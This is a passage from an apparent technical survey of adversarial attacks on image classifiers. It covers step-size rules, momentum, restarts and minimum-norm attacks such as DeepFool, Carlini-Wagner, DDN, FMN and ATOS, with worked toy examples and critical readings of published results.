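| SDM | 58.79% | 54.43% | 52.92% | 51.04% | 54.30% |
| AutoAttack | 58.70% | 55.10% | 53.24% | 51.39% | 54.61% |

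SDM performed nearly as well as AutoAttack with 15–20% of the computation. It beat projected gradient descent by an average of 5.0 percentage points but the Carlini–Wagner attack by only 1.8, so much of the improvement may come from including the strongest competing class in the objective. Auto-PGD stayed within one percentage point of projected gradient descent on every model, which suggests that both used cross-entropy. If so, their gap to SDM reflects both the loss and the staged search.

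Liu and colleagues chose the numbers of cycles, stages and steps by trial, partly on the models and defences used in the comparison, which may favour SDM. Their results also contradict their claim that SDM was the strongest individual attack at every budget. On the CIFAR-10 model with standard adversarial training, Auto-PGD was slightly ahead at an l∞ budget of 16/255 (92.93% against 92.63%) and at larger l∞ budgets.

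### Using several targets for an untargeted goal

An evaluator who accepts any wrong label can still aim at one class at a time. Gowal and colleagues call this MultiTargeted. Each run targets a wrong class t and maximises zₜ − z_y, and the attack succeeds if any run produces a wrong label.

A one-dimensional example with invented numbers shows how this can beat a direct untargeted attack. Suppose the perturbation δ lies between −1 and 1, and the correct class is 0. Class 1's score minus class 0's is −0.5 + 0.4δ, and class 2's score minus class 0's is −0.5 − 0.6δ. Only class 2's score can exceed class 0's, and only when δ is near −1.

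The direct attack maximises the larger of the two leads. From a positive starting point, it follows class 1 to δ = 1 and gets stuck there with a lead of −0.1. From a negative starting point, it follows class 2 to a lead of 0.1 and succeeds. Two random starts therefore succeed 75% of the time. Two MultiTargeted runs, one per wrong class, always succeed because the run for class 2 moves left from any starting point. Gowal and colleagues use a similar example, along with a harder case in which two random starts succeed only 25% of the time.

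Their proof generalises the example. In a linear model, each lead is a linear function, so gradient ascent over a convex permitted set finds that lead's maximum. But the largest of several leads can have more than one local maximum. One run per wrong class is therefore guaranteed to find the best perturbation if the model is linear throughout a convex permitted set.

Gowal and colleagues also simulated a million random linear classifiers with three classes. A direct attack with two starts succeeded on 96.16% of the inputs that could be attacked. The rate was 100% when both wrong classes were reachable but 92.39% when only one was. The lower rate matters for robust models because a good classifier leaves few wrong classes within reach.

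Deep networks are not linear, so the guarantee does not carry over. In 2019, Gowal and colleagues compared the attacks on three adversarially trained networks with equal numbers of gradient evaluations:

| Model | Robust accuracy, direct attack | Robust accuracy, MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 44.51% | 44.05% |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 53.70% | 53.07% |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 88.21% | 88.43% |

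The gains on CIFAR-10 are small, but the comparison did not favour MultiTargeted, because Gowal and colleagues tuned the direct attack by grid search and kept MultiTargeted's settings fixed. They attribute the opposite result on MNIST to that network's less linear behaviour around the images, which makes trying many starting points more useful. They measured how much the logit gradients varied near test images and found that the CIFAR-10 models were close to linear, while the MNIST model was not. MultiTargeted also worked better on a smaller, more linear MNIST model.

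On ImageNet, a run for each of the 999 wrong classes would take too long, so the experiments targeted only the classes with the highest logits. Two targets were enough to beat the direct attack on all three models tested. Under MultiTargeted, a network with extra denoising layers was about as robust as the plain version, although it had looked more robust under the direct attack.

### Success rates and difficult targets

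Recent evaluations mostly measure untargeted attacks. Yu and colleagues analysed targeted attacks but did not test them, and Liu and colleagues studied only untargeted ones. In 2026, SDM raised the error rate of CLIP-ViT-B/32, an undefended model trained on images and text, from 48.76% on unaltered images to 99.25% with a budget of 8/255. It raised the error rate of Swin-L, a transformer trained to resist attacks, from 21.38% to 70.31%.

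Targeted results are older. The 100% success rates that Chen and colleagues reported in 2018 came from undefended models. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reports that the iterative least-likely class method caused misclassification in more than 99% of cases, but this figure counts every wrong label, not just the target.

The difference can be large. In the three-class example, an l∞ perturbation just above 0.2 is enough to reach label B, while reaching C requires more than 0.75. C would need about 0.57 to overtake A alone and about 0.22 to overtake B alone. Overtaking both takes more because raising x₁ helps C against A but hurts it against B.

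Classes similar to the correct one are easier targets. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) gives the example of Siberian huskies and Alaskan malamutes, two wolf-like dogs. An untargeted attack can easily make an ImageNet classifier mistake one for the other, but the mistake does little harm. Kurakin and colleagues avoided such trivial mistakes by targeting the least likely class, which usually looks very different from the correct one, as an aeroplane does from a dog.

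Some images are also harder to attack than others, and the loss gives an early indication of which. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, ranked images by their margin loss during untargeted attacks on five defended models. Images that the attack eventually broke tended to rank higher than those that survived 2,000 passes, and they moved further up the ranking as the attack continued. Their method therefore drops the lowest-ranked images at each restart and uses the remaining passes on the others. On nearly 50 defended models, it found lower robust accuracies than earlier methods did while using about a tenth as many passes, although part of this reduction came from better starting points.

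## How large should each step be, and do the updates converge?

In the three-class example, every sign step had length 0.25, however large the gradient was. This fixed length makes the attack easy to tune, but the steps do not get shorter near an optimum.

### Why attacks normalise the gradient

A sign step and its l2 counterpart both normalise the gradient, so α alone sets the length of the step.

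An invented one-dimensional loss, L(δ) = 1 − (δ − 0.3)², shows the effect. The attacker starts at δ = 0 and maximises the loss over δ between −1 and 1. The maximum is at δ = 0.3.

| Pass t | Normalised step of 0.25 | Normalised step of 0.25/t | Plain gradient times 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.150 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.375 | 0.225 |
| 3 | 0.250 | 0.292 | 0.263 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.354 | 0.281 |
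| 5 | 0.250 | 0.304 | 0.291 |

The fixed normalised step jumps back and forth across the optimum forever. The shrinking step also overshoots, but by less and less. Plain gradient steps settle without a schedule because the derivative approaches zero.

However, the plain gradient depends on the scale of the loss. If the loss were 1,000 times as large, the first two columns would stay the same, but the plain attack would compute a first step of 150 and then bounce between 1 and −1. If the loss were 1,000 times smaller, the plain attack's first step would be only 0.00015.

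Steps can also shrink too fast. If the attacker halved the step after every pass, the steps would total at most 0.5, so the attack could never reach an optimum at 0.8. Steps of 0.25/t avoid this problem because their sum grows without bound.

Oscillation does no harm to a pixel whose best value lies at the edge of the budget, because projection keeps the pixel's value there. This may be why fixed steps often work well under l∞ budgets, where attacks use most of the allowed perturbation.

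### Momentum and cosine decay

The momentum iterative fast gradient sign method (MI-FGSM) replaces the current gradient g with a running sum m:

m ← μm + g / ‖g‖₁

x' ← P(x' + α sign(m))

The factor μ sets how much of the previous gradient sum carries over to each step. Dividing each new gradient by its l1 norm keeps one large gradient from dominating the sum. Suppose μ = 1 and the first two gradients are (3, 1) and (8, −2). After division they add up to (1.55, 0.05), so the second pixel keeps getting brighter. Without division the sum would be (11, −1), and that pixel would get darker in the second step.

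*Adapting Step-size* (Tao, Bao and colleagues, 2023) reports that MI-FGSM won both the targeted and untargeted attack competitions at NIPS 2017. Momentum smooths the update direction but does not make updates with a fixed step size converge. On the one-dimensional loss, with μ = 1 and steps of 0.25, the accumulated gradient carries δ further past the optimum, and δ swings between 0 and 0.75.

Cosine decay shrinks the step on a fixed timetable. In their 2022 work on Adaptive Auto Attack, Liu and colleagues used

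α_t = (ε/2)(1 + cos(π(t mod N)/N))

with N = 30 passes per run, numbered from 0. The step starts at ε, falls to half of that at pass 15, and is about 0.003ε on the last pass. The next run starts at ε again. The steps of one run add up to 15.5ε, enough to cross the permitted range of 2ε several times. The timetable ignores the loss, so it shortens the step even when the attack is making good progress.

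### Auto-PGD

In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD to adjust its step size according to the attack's progress. They had found that fixed-step attacks stop improving after a few iterations unless the step is extremely small, and that very small steps did not give better results. The number of iterations is therefore a poor indicator of an attack's strength.

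The first step size is 2ε, the full width of an l∞ budget. Each update combines a projected step with the previous move:

z = P(x' + αu)

x'_new = P(x' + 0.75(z − x') + 0.25(x' − x'_old))

Here u is the normalised gradient, which for l∞ means its signs. At set checkpoints, the attack halves α if either of two conditions holds:

1. Fewer than 75% of the updates since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
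2. The attack did not halve the step at the last checkpoint, and the best loss has not improved since then.

After halving the step, the attack returns to the best point it has found. On the one-dimensional loss, a fixed step that oscillates raises the loss on only half of its passes, so it would trigger the first condition. The second condition detects cycles that the first can miss. For example, an attack might raise the loss on four passes, lose all the progress on the fifth, and repeat. It raises the loss on 80% of its passes, which is above the threshold, but its best loss never improves.

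The user chooses only the number of passes. The first checkpoint comes after 22% of them, and each later interval is three percentage points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6%. With 100 passes, the checkpoints are at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. This schedule gives the attack a long period to explore with large steps before it searches more locally. An attack that halves its step at the first seven checkpoints ends with steps of ε/64.

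Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of projected gradient descent (three step sizes, each with and without momentum) on 43 models from 2020 or earlier. The middle columns show average robust accuracy, so lower numbers mean stronger attacks. The fixed-step column shows the version that was most often the strongest of the six, which used momentum and steps of ε/4.

| Loss | Fixed steps | Auto-PGD | Models on which Auto-PGD beat all six |
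|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% | 32 of 43 |
| Margin | 50.42% | 49.46% | 37 of 43 |
| Difference-of-logits ratio | 50.47% | 48.53% | 35 of 43 |

Auto-PGD gained between 0.8 and 1.9 percentage points. Switching from cross-entropy to the margin loss gained 4.4 points even with fixed steps, so the loss mattered more than the step rule on these models. Auto-PGD's main practical advantage is that nobody has to tune the step for each model. It did worse mainly on models with misleading gradients, where a constant step of 2ε worked best.

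### Random starts and restarts

A step rule can improve the search only around the path the attack follows. If the one-dimensional loss had a second, higher peak near −0.8, an attack that started at 0 and climbed the peak at 0.3 would miss it. Projected gradient descent therefore usually starts from a random point, with each component of δ drawn uniformly between −ε and ε. Evaluators often repeat the attack from several such points and count an image as robust only if every run fails.

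If one run succeeds with probability q, then R independent runs succeed at least once with probability 1 − (1 − q)^R. For q = 0.1, ten runs give a 65% chance and fifty give 99.5%. R runs take R times as many passes as one run, and restarts cannot help if q is zero.

Output-diversified initialisation (ODI) is meant to make the starting points more varied. It draws a random weight for each class, takes a few sign steps of size ε that raise the weighted sum of the logits, and starts the attack from there. Liu and colleagues ran it with 50 restarts. Each restart used seven passes to find the starting point and 30 for the attack, for a total of 1,850 passes per image.

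Liu and colleagues found that the weights behind successful attacks on 11 defended models were not evenly distributed. On some models, the successful starts tended to lower the correct class's logit, as one would expect, but on others they tended to raise it. Liu and colleagues suspect that gradients are misleading in the second group. Their method records the successful weights from the first run. In later runs, it favours the same signs for the correct class and one randomly chosen wrong class, and keeps the weights for the remaining classes random.

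The first gradient can matter too. In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026) kept Auto-PGD's step rule but used cross-entropy for the first gradient estimate and the logit ratio afterwards. A refined version, A+, also uses its first few updates to push each image away from its tenth-ranked class. The table gives robust accuracy at an l∞ budget of 8/255 for adversarially trained WRN-28-10 networks, with attack time in seconds in brackets.

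| Data | Logit ratio only | Cross-entropy start | A+ | Targeted runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 68.23% (276) | 67.67% (276) | 67.44% (275) | 67.29% (1,938) |
| CIFAR-100 | 39.59% (216) | 39.00% (215) | 38.94% (215) | 38.81% (1,241) |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 66.21% (739) | 65.11% (739) | 64.72% (742) | 64.02% (4,965) |
| TinyImageNet | 32.52% (647) | 31.44% (648) | 31.40% (648) | 31.28% (3,294) |

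A+ came within 0.7 percentage points of the targeted runs, which took five to seven times as long. Reversing the order of the losses weakened the attack on every model where this was tested.

### Sign attacks as gradient methods with unusual step sizes

None of these experiments explains whether the updates converge. Tao and colleagues approached the question through the link between sign attacks and the optimiser AdaGrad. For component i on pass t, AdaGrad computes

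x'ᵢ ← P(x'ᵢ + (α/√t) · gᵢ/√vᵢ)

where vᵢ is the average of gᵢ² over all passes so far. Using only the current gradient, with vᵢ = gᵢ²/t, turns the update into a sign step and also cancels the factor 1/√t that would have made the steps shrink. MI-FGSM fits the same scheme, as an ordinary momentum method with an unusual scaling of each component.

AdaGrad has a convergence proof for convex problems, but it does not carry over to these altered steps, which oscillate in the first table even though the loss there has a single smooth peak. Tao and colleagues therefore restored the average and dropped the sign function, which gave the attacks AdaI-FGM and, with momentum, AdaMI-FGM. On the one-dimensional loss with α = 0.25, the version without momentum reaches 0.250, 0.291, 0.298 and 0.300 in four passes. The later steps are shorter because the average still includes the large first gradient, and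 the scale of the loss still cancels out.

In December 2025, *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* extended this work with an attack called AdaMI. It keeps MI-FGSM's running sum m but divides each component by the square root of

vᵢ ← βvᵢ + (1 − β)mᵢ²

AdaMI scales each step using an average of squared momentum, whereas most adaptive optimisers average squared gradients. With β = 0, the scaled momentum reduces to the sign of the momentum m, as in MI-FGSM. AdaMI's steps also shrink in proportion to 1/√t, so the user does not have to fix the number of iterations in advance.

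The paper proves that the loss at the average of all T iterates approaches the maximum, with a gap that shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T. The proof requires a bounded permitted set, bounded gradients, momentum that fades over time, and a loss that is concave in the input. The last assumption is the hardest to defend because the cross-entropy of a linear classifier is convex in the input, so the theorem does not cover untargeted attacks even on the four-pixel toy classifier. It would apply to a targeted attack on that classifier, since minimising a convex loss is the same as maximising a concave one, but the paper studies untargeted attacks. The paper bases its argument for local concavity on the fact that a successful attack raises the loss, but a convex function can rise too. The theorem also applies to the average iterate, while the algorithm returns the last one.

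The experiments instead measured how often adversarial examples built on one model fool others. They used 1,000 ImageNet images, ten passes and an l∞ budget of 8/255, with an undefended ResNet-34 as the surrogate. The first three columns give success rates. The last gives the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which is higher when the changed images, as a group, differ more from the originals.

| Attack | Inception-v3 | Swin-T | Defended Inception-ResNet | FID |
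|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative sign method | 20.6% | 13.5% | 8.8% | 11.7 |
| Auto-PGD | 20.8% | 11.5% | 8.2% | 10.5 |
| AdaGrad | 21.4% | 14.4% | 9.2% | 13.5 |
| MI-FGSM | 36.8% | 26.0% | 15.1% | 30.3 |
| AdaMI | 38.4% | 28.0% | 15.5% | 34.6 |

Momentum made a much larger difference than the new scaling, which had a small effect. AdaMI beat MI-FGSM by 0.4 to 2.0 percentage points on these models, but it also changed the images more, as measured by FID, which may account for part of the gain. For another model, ViT-S, the paper reports AdaMI's success rate as 19.1% in one table and 18.4% in another, so repeated runs are needed to confirm differences of this size. AdaMI took 23.8 seconds, compared with 20.9 for MI-FGSM. All five attacks fooled the surrogate at least 99.6% of the time, so better convergence could hardly have raised the success rate there.

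### The limit of very small steps

In their 2024 analysis of adversarial flows (revised 2025), Weigand, Roith and Burger ask what path an attack follows as its steps become infinitely short. They fix the total distance T and divide it into n steps of length T/n. As n grows, the path approaches a continuous curve that climbs the loss as steeply as possible without exceeding a speed of 1 in the chosen norm. The fast gradient sign method approximates this curve crudely with a single step, and the iterative sign method approximates it more finely with several.

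On the one-dimensional loss, the curve moves from 0 to 0.3 at constant speed and stops abruptly. A sign attack with fixed steps keeps oscillating around 0.3, but the oscillation is never wider than one step, so it disappears as the step size shrinks to zero. The theorem is compatible with the earlier failure to converge because it describes a series of attacks with shorter and shorter steps, while the first table follows a single attack that keeps the same step size as the number of passes grows.

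Like the Frank–Wolfe bound, the proof assumes that the gradient changes at a limited rate, but in a ReLU network the gradient jumps when a unit switches on or off. For l∞ budgets, the result covers attacks that use projection, because a clipped sign step is still the best permitted step. With an l2 budget, a step followed by projection can miss the best permitted step. The result for other norms therefore covers only attacks whose step lengths sum to at most ε, since these never need projection.

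Even then, Weigand and colleagues prove convergence only along a subsequence. As the steps shrink, some subsequence of the paths approaches a steepest curve, but another subsequence might approach a different one. They show that such curves need not be unique. If the loss depends only on the first of two pixels, the second can stay fixed or change as fast as the first without affecting the loss, and under the l∞ norm both paths are equally steep.

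The theorem does not give the step size needed for a given accuracy, and the curve it describes can end at a local maximum. AdaMI's theorem guarantees convergence to a global maximum and gives a rate, but it assumes concavity. The Frank–Wolfe bound guarantees only a nearly stationary point. None of these results guarantees a wrong label after a finite number of passes, since the permitted set may not contain a misclassified input.

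### Can the path reveal how robust a model is?

An attack's path might still be informative without a convergence guarantee. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) tested this on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grey images of clothing. Durgule trained three versions of a small convolutional network, one on ordinary images and two with adversarial examples, at l∞ budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. He measured robust accuracy using projected gradient descent with 20 iterations, a step size of a quarter of the budget, and three restarts.

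| Training | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy at 0.1 | Robust accuracy at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.61% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Adversarial, 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

For each network, Durgule also recorded the full path from one random start for 3,000 correctly classified images. At a budget of 0.1, the two adversarially trained networks had similar average final losses, 0.388 and 0.440. Their robust accuracy at that budget differed by only 2.3 percentage points, so the similar loss curves are unsurprising. Durgule concludes that the loss curve is a poor guide to robustness, but he bases this on a contrast between these losses and a 60-point gap in robust accuracy at a budget of 0.2.

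His results on gradient direction are more informative. He measured the cosine similarity between successive gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. On the first step, it averaged 0.76 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.20 for the one trained at 0.2. The two networks were almost equally robust at the budget he used for this measurement, so the steadiness of the gradient direction did not indicate how robust they were.

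Durgule prefers to count the passes before the label first changes, and reports that this count clearly separates the networks. It does separate the ordinary network, which mostly failed on the first update, from the other two. But the accuracies in the table imply that about 85% and 89% of the images those two classified correctly survived the full attack at 0.1, so most of their images have no count to compare.

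Durgule acknowledges that the study covers one dataset and one small architecture. He also takes the fact that the loss levelled off within 20 passes as a sign that the attack ran long enough. But the losses in Croce and Hein's fixed-step attacks also levelled off, and Auto-PGD reached higher ones.

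## How do attacks find the smallest perturbation?

A minimum-norm attack has to find both the size and the direction of the perturbation, whereas Auto-PGD searches within a given budget. For a linear model, a one-line formula gives both, and several attacks on deep networks apply that formula repeatedly.

### The distance to a linear boundary

Let m(x) be the margin loss. For an untargeted attack, it is the correct class's logit minus the largest other logit, so it is positive while the label holds and zero on the boundary. If m is linear with gradient g, a perturbation of size r lowers it by at most r‖g‖_q, where ‖g‖_q is the dual norm from the selection rules. The smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary therefore has size

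m(x) / ‖g‖_q

With a margin of 2 and g = (3, 4), the results are:

| Norm | Dual norm of g | Smallest size | Perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| l2 | 5 | 0.4 | (−0.24, −0.32) |
| l∞ | 7 | 0.286 | (−0.286, −0.286) |
| l1 | 4 | 0.5 | (0, −0.5) |

Each perturbation lowers the margin by exactly 2. The two classes then tie, so the attacker has to make the perturbation slightly larger to change the label.

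### DeepFool

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) applied this formula to deep networks. On each pass, the attack treats the network as linear around the current image, moves to the estimated boundary, and computes a new gradient there for the next pass. For the l2 norm, the step is −m(x')g/‖g‖₂².

The margin m(x) = 2 − x₁ − x₂ + x₁²/4, invented to illustrate the process, has a curved boundary. The attack starts at (0, 0), and the inputs may take any value.

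| Pass | Point | Margin | Gradient | l2 distance from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | 2 | (−1, −1) | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 1) | 0.25 | (−0.5, −1) | 1.414 |
| 2 | (1.1, 1.2) | 0.0025 | (−0.45, −1) | 1.628 |
| 3 | (1.101, 1.202) | 0.0000002 | – | 1.630 |

With two classes, this is Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero. In this example, the points approach the boundary without crossing it, so DeepFool multiplies the total perturbation by 1.02. The label then changes at a distance of 1.663.

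The nearest boundary point is at about (0.81, 1.36), a distance of 1.578. DeepFool misses it because the first step follows the gradient at the start, and the later steps only correct the remaining margin. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that the method is greedy and may not find the smallest perturbation.

With several classes, the attack estimates the distance to each other class and steps towards the nearest. For the four-pixel toy image, class 4 is at an l2 distance of 1/√23 = 0.209 and class 7 at 2/3 = 0.667, so the attack steps towards class 4. The class with the second-highest logit is not always the nearest, because the distance depends on both the gap between the logits and how steeply that gap changes with the input.

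DeepFool is quick, but on robust models it can find perturbations much larger than necessary. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) tested it on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues. DeepFool's successful perturbations had an average l2 length of 1.49, while those of the paper's own attack averaged 0.67.

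### The Carlini–Wagner attack

A fixed-budget attack can use projection because the nearest point in a norm ball usually has a simple formula, but no such formula exists for the nearest image with a given label. An older solution replaces the condition on the label with a penalty. The 2013 paper that introduced adversarial examples minimised c‖δ‖₂² plus the loss for the target label, and searched for the best c by bisection.

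Carlini and Wagner kept this structure but put the weight on the other term and replaced the loss. Their l2 attack solves

minimise ‖x' − x‖₂² + C · max(m(x'), −κ)

where m is the margin loss for the target label. The second term stops falling once the target leads by κ, the confidence that the attacker wants. For the smallest perturbation, κ is 0.

To keep the pixels valid, the attack optimises a new variable w instead of the pixels:

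x' = (tanh(w) + 1) / 2

The tanh function always lies between −1 and 1, so every pixel lies between 0 and 1 whatever w is, and the optimiser, Adam, can run without clipping. However, changing w moves a pixel less when it is near either limit. A small change in w moves a pixel at 0.9 about a third as far as one at 0.5. A pixel at exactly 1 would need an infinite w, so the code has to start slightly inside the range.

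In the linear example, the weight C determines whether the attack reaches the boundary. At distance d along the best l2 direction, the margin is 2 − 5d, so the attack minimises d² + C · max(2 − 5d, 0). If C is below 0.16, the minimum is at d = 2.5C, which is short of the boundary, and the attack fails. If C is 0.16 or more, the minimum is exactly at the boundary, d = 0.4.

In practice, a much larger weight still makes plain gradient descent overshoot. With C = 16 and a learning rate of 0.01, the first step reaches d = 0.8, twice the necessary distance. After that, only the distance term acts, and it shortens the perturbation by 2% per pass, so returning to near 0.4 takes about 34 more passes.

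The smallest weight that works is 2d/‖g‖₂, where d is the distance to the boundary and g is the gradient. An image twice as far from the boundary with a gradient half as steep therefore needs four times the weight. Rony and colleagues found that the best weights for MNIST images ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of 65,536, and that attacks on adversarially trained models often needed larger weights.

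The attacker does not know d in advance and has to search for C separately for each image. Suppose the search starts at 0.01, multiplies C by ten until the attack succeeds, and then bisects. In the linear example, it tries 0.01, 0.1, 1, 0.55, 0.325, 0.213, 0.156, 0.184 and 0.170. Each of these nine values requires a complete new attack. Rony and colleagues measured an average of 54,007 gradient computations per MNIST image when each attack could take up to 10,000 passes.

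### Changing the radius after every pass

Rony and colleagues avoided the search by separating the perturbation's direction from its length, hence the name "decoupling direction and norm" (DDN). On each pass, the attack first updates the radius:

ε ← (1 − γ)ε, if the current image has the wrong label

ε ← (1 + γ)ε, otherwise

It then takes a step of length α along the normalised cross-entropy gradient, u, and rescales the result to the new radius:

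δ ← ε (δ + αu) / ‖δ + αu‖₂

Finally, it clips the pixels to the valid range. Here are four passes on the curved example, with a starting radius of 1.5, γ = 0.05 and α = 1:

| Pass | Label before the pass | New radius | New point | New margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | 1.575 | (1.11, 1.11) | 0.083 |
| 2 | correct | 1.654 | (0.99, 1.32) | −0.069 |
| 3 | wrong | 1.571 | (0.86, 1.32) | 0.010 |
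| 4 | correct | 1.650 | (0.87, 1.40) | −0.082 |

The direction improves on every pass. The ratio of the second component to the first rises from 1 to 1.62, close to the optimal 1.68. The radius oscillates around the boundary, and one success followed by one failure multiplies it by 1 − γ², a reduction of 0.25%. The attack returns the smallest successful perturbation it found. Here its size is 1.650, slightly smaller than DeepFool's 1.663 but above the minimum of 1.578.

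Rony and colleagues used a starting radius of 1 and reduced α from 1 to 0.01 during the run. They chose γ = 0.05 so that 100 successes in a row would shrink the radius to about 0.006, roughly the smallest change that remains after rounding to 256 brightness levels. Their untargeted results on undefended models from 2018 or earlier show how much the search over C costs:

| Attack | Gradients per image, MNIST / ImageNet | Average l2 length, MNIST / ImageNet |
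|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, nine weights | 54,007 / 21,309 | 1.396 / 0.469 |
| Carlini–Wagner, four weights of 25 passes | 100 / 63 | 1.738 / 1.581 |
| Carlini–Wagner, one weight of 100 passes | 100 / 48 | 1.592 / 0.986 |
| DDN, 100 passes | 100 / 100 | 1.456 / 0.383 |

The penalty attack needs its many passes. A version that used a single weight succeeded on only 31.7% of MNIST images when aimed at the hardest target for each, while DDN succeeded on all of them with the same number of passes as that version.

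DDN works only for the l2 norm and depends on its starting radius. If the smallest perturbation has length 0.01, for example, the attack needs about 90 successes in a row to get down from 1. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, addressed both problems with an attack called FMN. It updates the radius in one of three ways:

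no success so far: ε ← ‖δ‖ₚ + m(x') / ‖g‖_q

label now correct, but an earlier success: ε ← (1 + γ)ε

label now wrong: ε ← the smaller of (1 − γ)ε and the best size so far

The first rule is the linear distance formula, measured from the current point. On the curved example, it sets the radius to 1.414 on the first pass and to 1.414 + 0.25/1.118 = 1.638 on the second. With steps of length 2, the second pass changes the label. After that, FMN adjusts the radius by a small fraction γ, on the assumption that the boundary is near. A cosine schedule shrinks γ, so the radius gradually stops swinging across the boundary, while DDN's radius keeps changing by 5%.

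FMN then takes a normalised gradient step on the margin loss and projects the result onto the ball of radius ε. DDN instead stretches a short perturbation to the full radius, which Pintor and colleagues say hinders the search under sparse norms. For l0, FMN's projection keeps the ε largest components. *HO-FMN*, a 2024 follow-up, describes a variant that starts with an unlimited radius so that the radius doesn't constrain the first steps.

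In the 2021 experiments, FMN found clearly smaller l1 perturbations than competing attacks, but its l2 and l∞ perturbations were about the same size as theirs. Pintor and colleagues suspect that noisy gradients and flat regions on robust models limited its performance.

### Updating the penalty weight during the run

The penalty approach can also avoid restarts. PDPGD (primal-dual proximal gradient descent), an attack from 2021, treats the weight as a second variable, λ, and updates it alongside the perturbation. The perturbation moves to lower ‖δ‖ + λm(x + δ), while the weight moves to raise it. In its simplest form, the second update is

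λ ← max(0, λ + βm(x + δ))

where β is a step size. The weight rises while the label is still correct and falls after a success. If the linear example uses squared distance, as the Carlini–Wagner attack does, the two updates balance at λ = 0.16 and d = 0.4. The nine-step search was looking for the same weight.

Norms such as l1 have no derivative where a component is zero, so PDPGD handles them with a proximal step. For l1, this step moves every component towards zero by a fixed amount, stopping at zero. If the amount is 0.1, the perturbation (0.30, −0.05, 0.12) becomes (0.20, 0, 0.02). Gradient steps on the margin then restore the components that the attack needs.

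### Replacing the count of changed pixels

The l0 count is harder still. Like the predicted label, it changes only in jumps, so gradient descent cannot use it. The 2025 attack σ-zero replaces the count with a smooth function:

Σᵢ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ)

Each term is 0 for an unchanged component and close to 1 for a large change. For δ = (0.5, 0.1, 0.01, 0) and the default σ = 0.001, the terms are 0.996, 0.909, 0.091 and 0. Their sum is 2.0, although three components have changed. Reducing σ to 0.00001 gives 2.9, closer to the true count, but confines the useful derivatives to a narrower range around zero.

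Because of the function's shape, gradient descent removes small changes and leaves large ones almost untouched. At σ = 0.001, the derivative is about 1,000 times as large for the component at 0.01 as for the one at 0.5.

Since gradient steps rarely make a component exactly zero, σ-zero also sets every component below a threshold to zero. With the default starting threshold of 0.3, only the first component in the example would remain. The attack raises the threshold after a success and lowers it after a failure, much as DDN adjusts its radius.

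ATOS (Attack Through Overlapping Sparsity), from October 2025, extends the smooth count to groups of components. Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, minimise the targeted cross-entropy plus two penalties. One approximates the l∞ norm, and the other adds up, over all groups,

1 − exp(−(sum of squared changes in the group) / 2σ²)

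If each group is one pixel with three colour channels, changing more channels after the first adds little to the penalty. Suppose σ = 0.05 and one channel has changed by 0.1, so the penalty is 0.865. Changing the other two channels by the same amount raises it only to 0.998. If each channel were its own group, the penalty would rise to 2.59.

Overlapping groups favour connected regions. If the groups are all the 4 × 4 windows in an image, changing one pixel well away from the edge affects 16 windows. Changing two neighbouring pixels affects 20, while changing two distant ones affects 32.

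ATOS starts with a large σ, for which the count is convex and behaves like a squared l2 norm, and then reduces σ in stages. Finally, it rounds the pixels to valid brightness levels, which turns tiny changes into exact zeros. If the attack fails, ATOS increases the weight of the cross-entropy and starts again, so it still restarts like a penalty method.

Heshmati and colleagues report a 100% success rate on undefended CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the algorithm repeats with a larger weight until it succeeds. The number of changed pixels is more informative. The table gives averages for untargeted attacks and for the least likely target:

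| Attack | Small CIFAR-10 network | ResNet-152, ImageNet | ViT-S/16, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-l0 | 7 / 22 | 393 / 2,496 | 170 / 2,966 |
| GSA-SCAD | 15 / 38 | 503 / 1,338 | 142 / 520 |
| ATOS, pixel groups | 6 / 16 | 98 / 396 | 211 / 501 |

ATOS changed far fewer pixels than both competing attacks on ResNet-152. On the vision transformer, both changed fewer pixels than ATOS in the untargeted case, which contradicts the paper's claim that ATOS consistently changes the fewest. In untargeted attacks on the two ImageNet models, the version with overlapping windows also changed more pixels than GSE, an earlier group-sparse attack, but concentrated them in fewer blocks.

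### Turning one kind of attack into the other

A search over budgets turns any fixed-budget attack into a minimum-norm one. The attacker runs it at a middle budget, lowers the budget after a success, raises it after a failure, and keeps the smallest successful perturbation. On the four-pixel toy image, the search for an l∞ perturbation between 0 and 0.5 goes as follows:

| Run | Budget | Result | Remaining range |
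|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | success | 0 to 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.125 | success | 0 to 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.0625 | failure | 0.0625 to 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.0938 | failure | 0.0938 to 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.1094 | failure | 0.1094 to 0.125 |
| 6 | 0.1172 | success | 0.1094 to 0.1172 |

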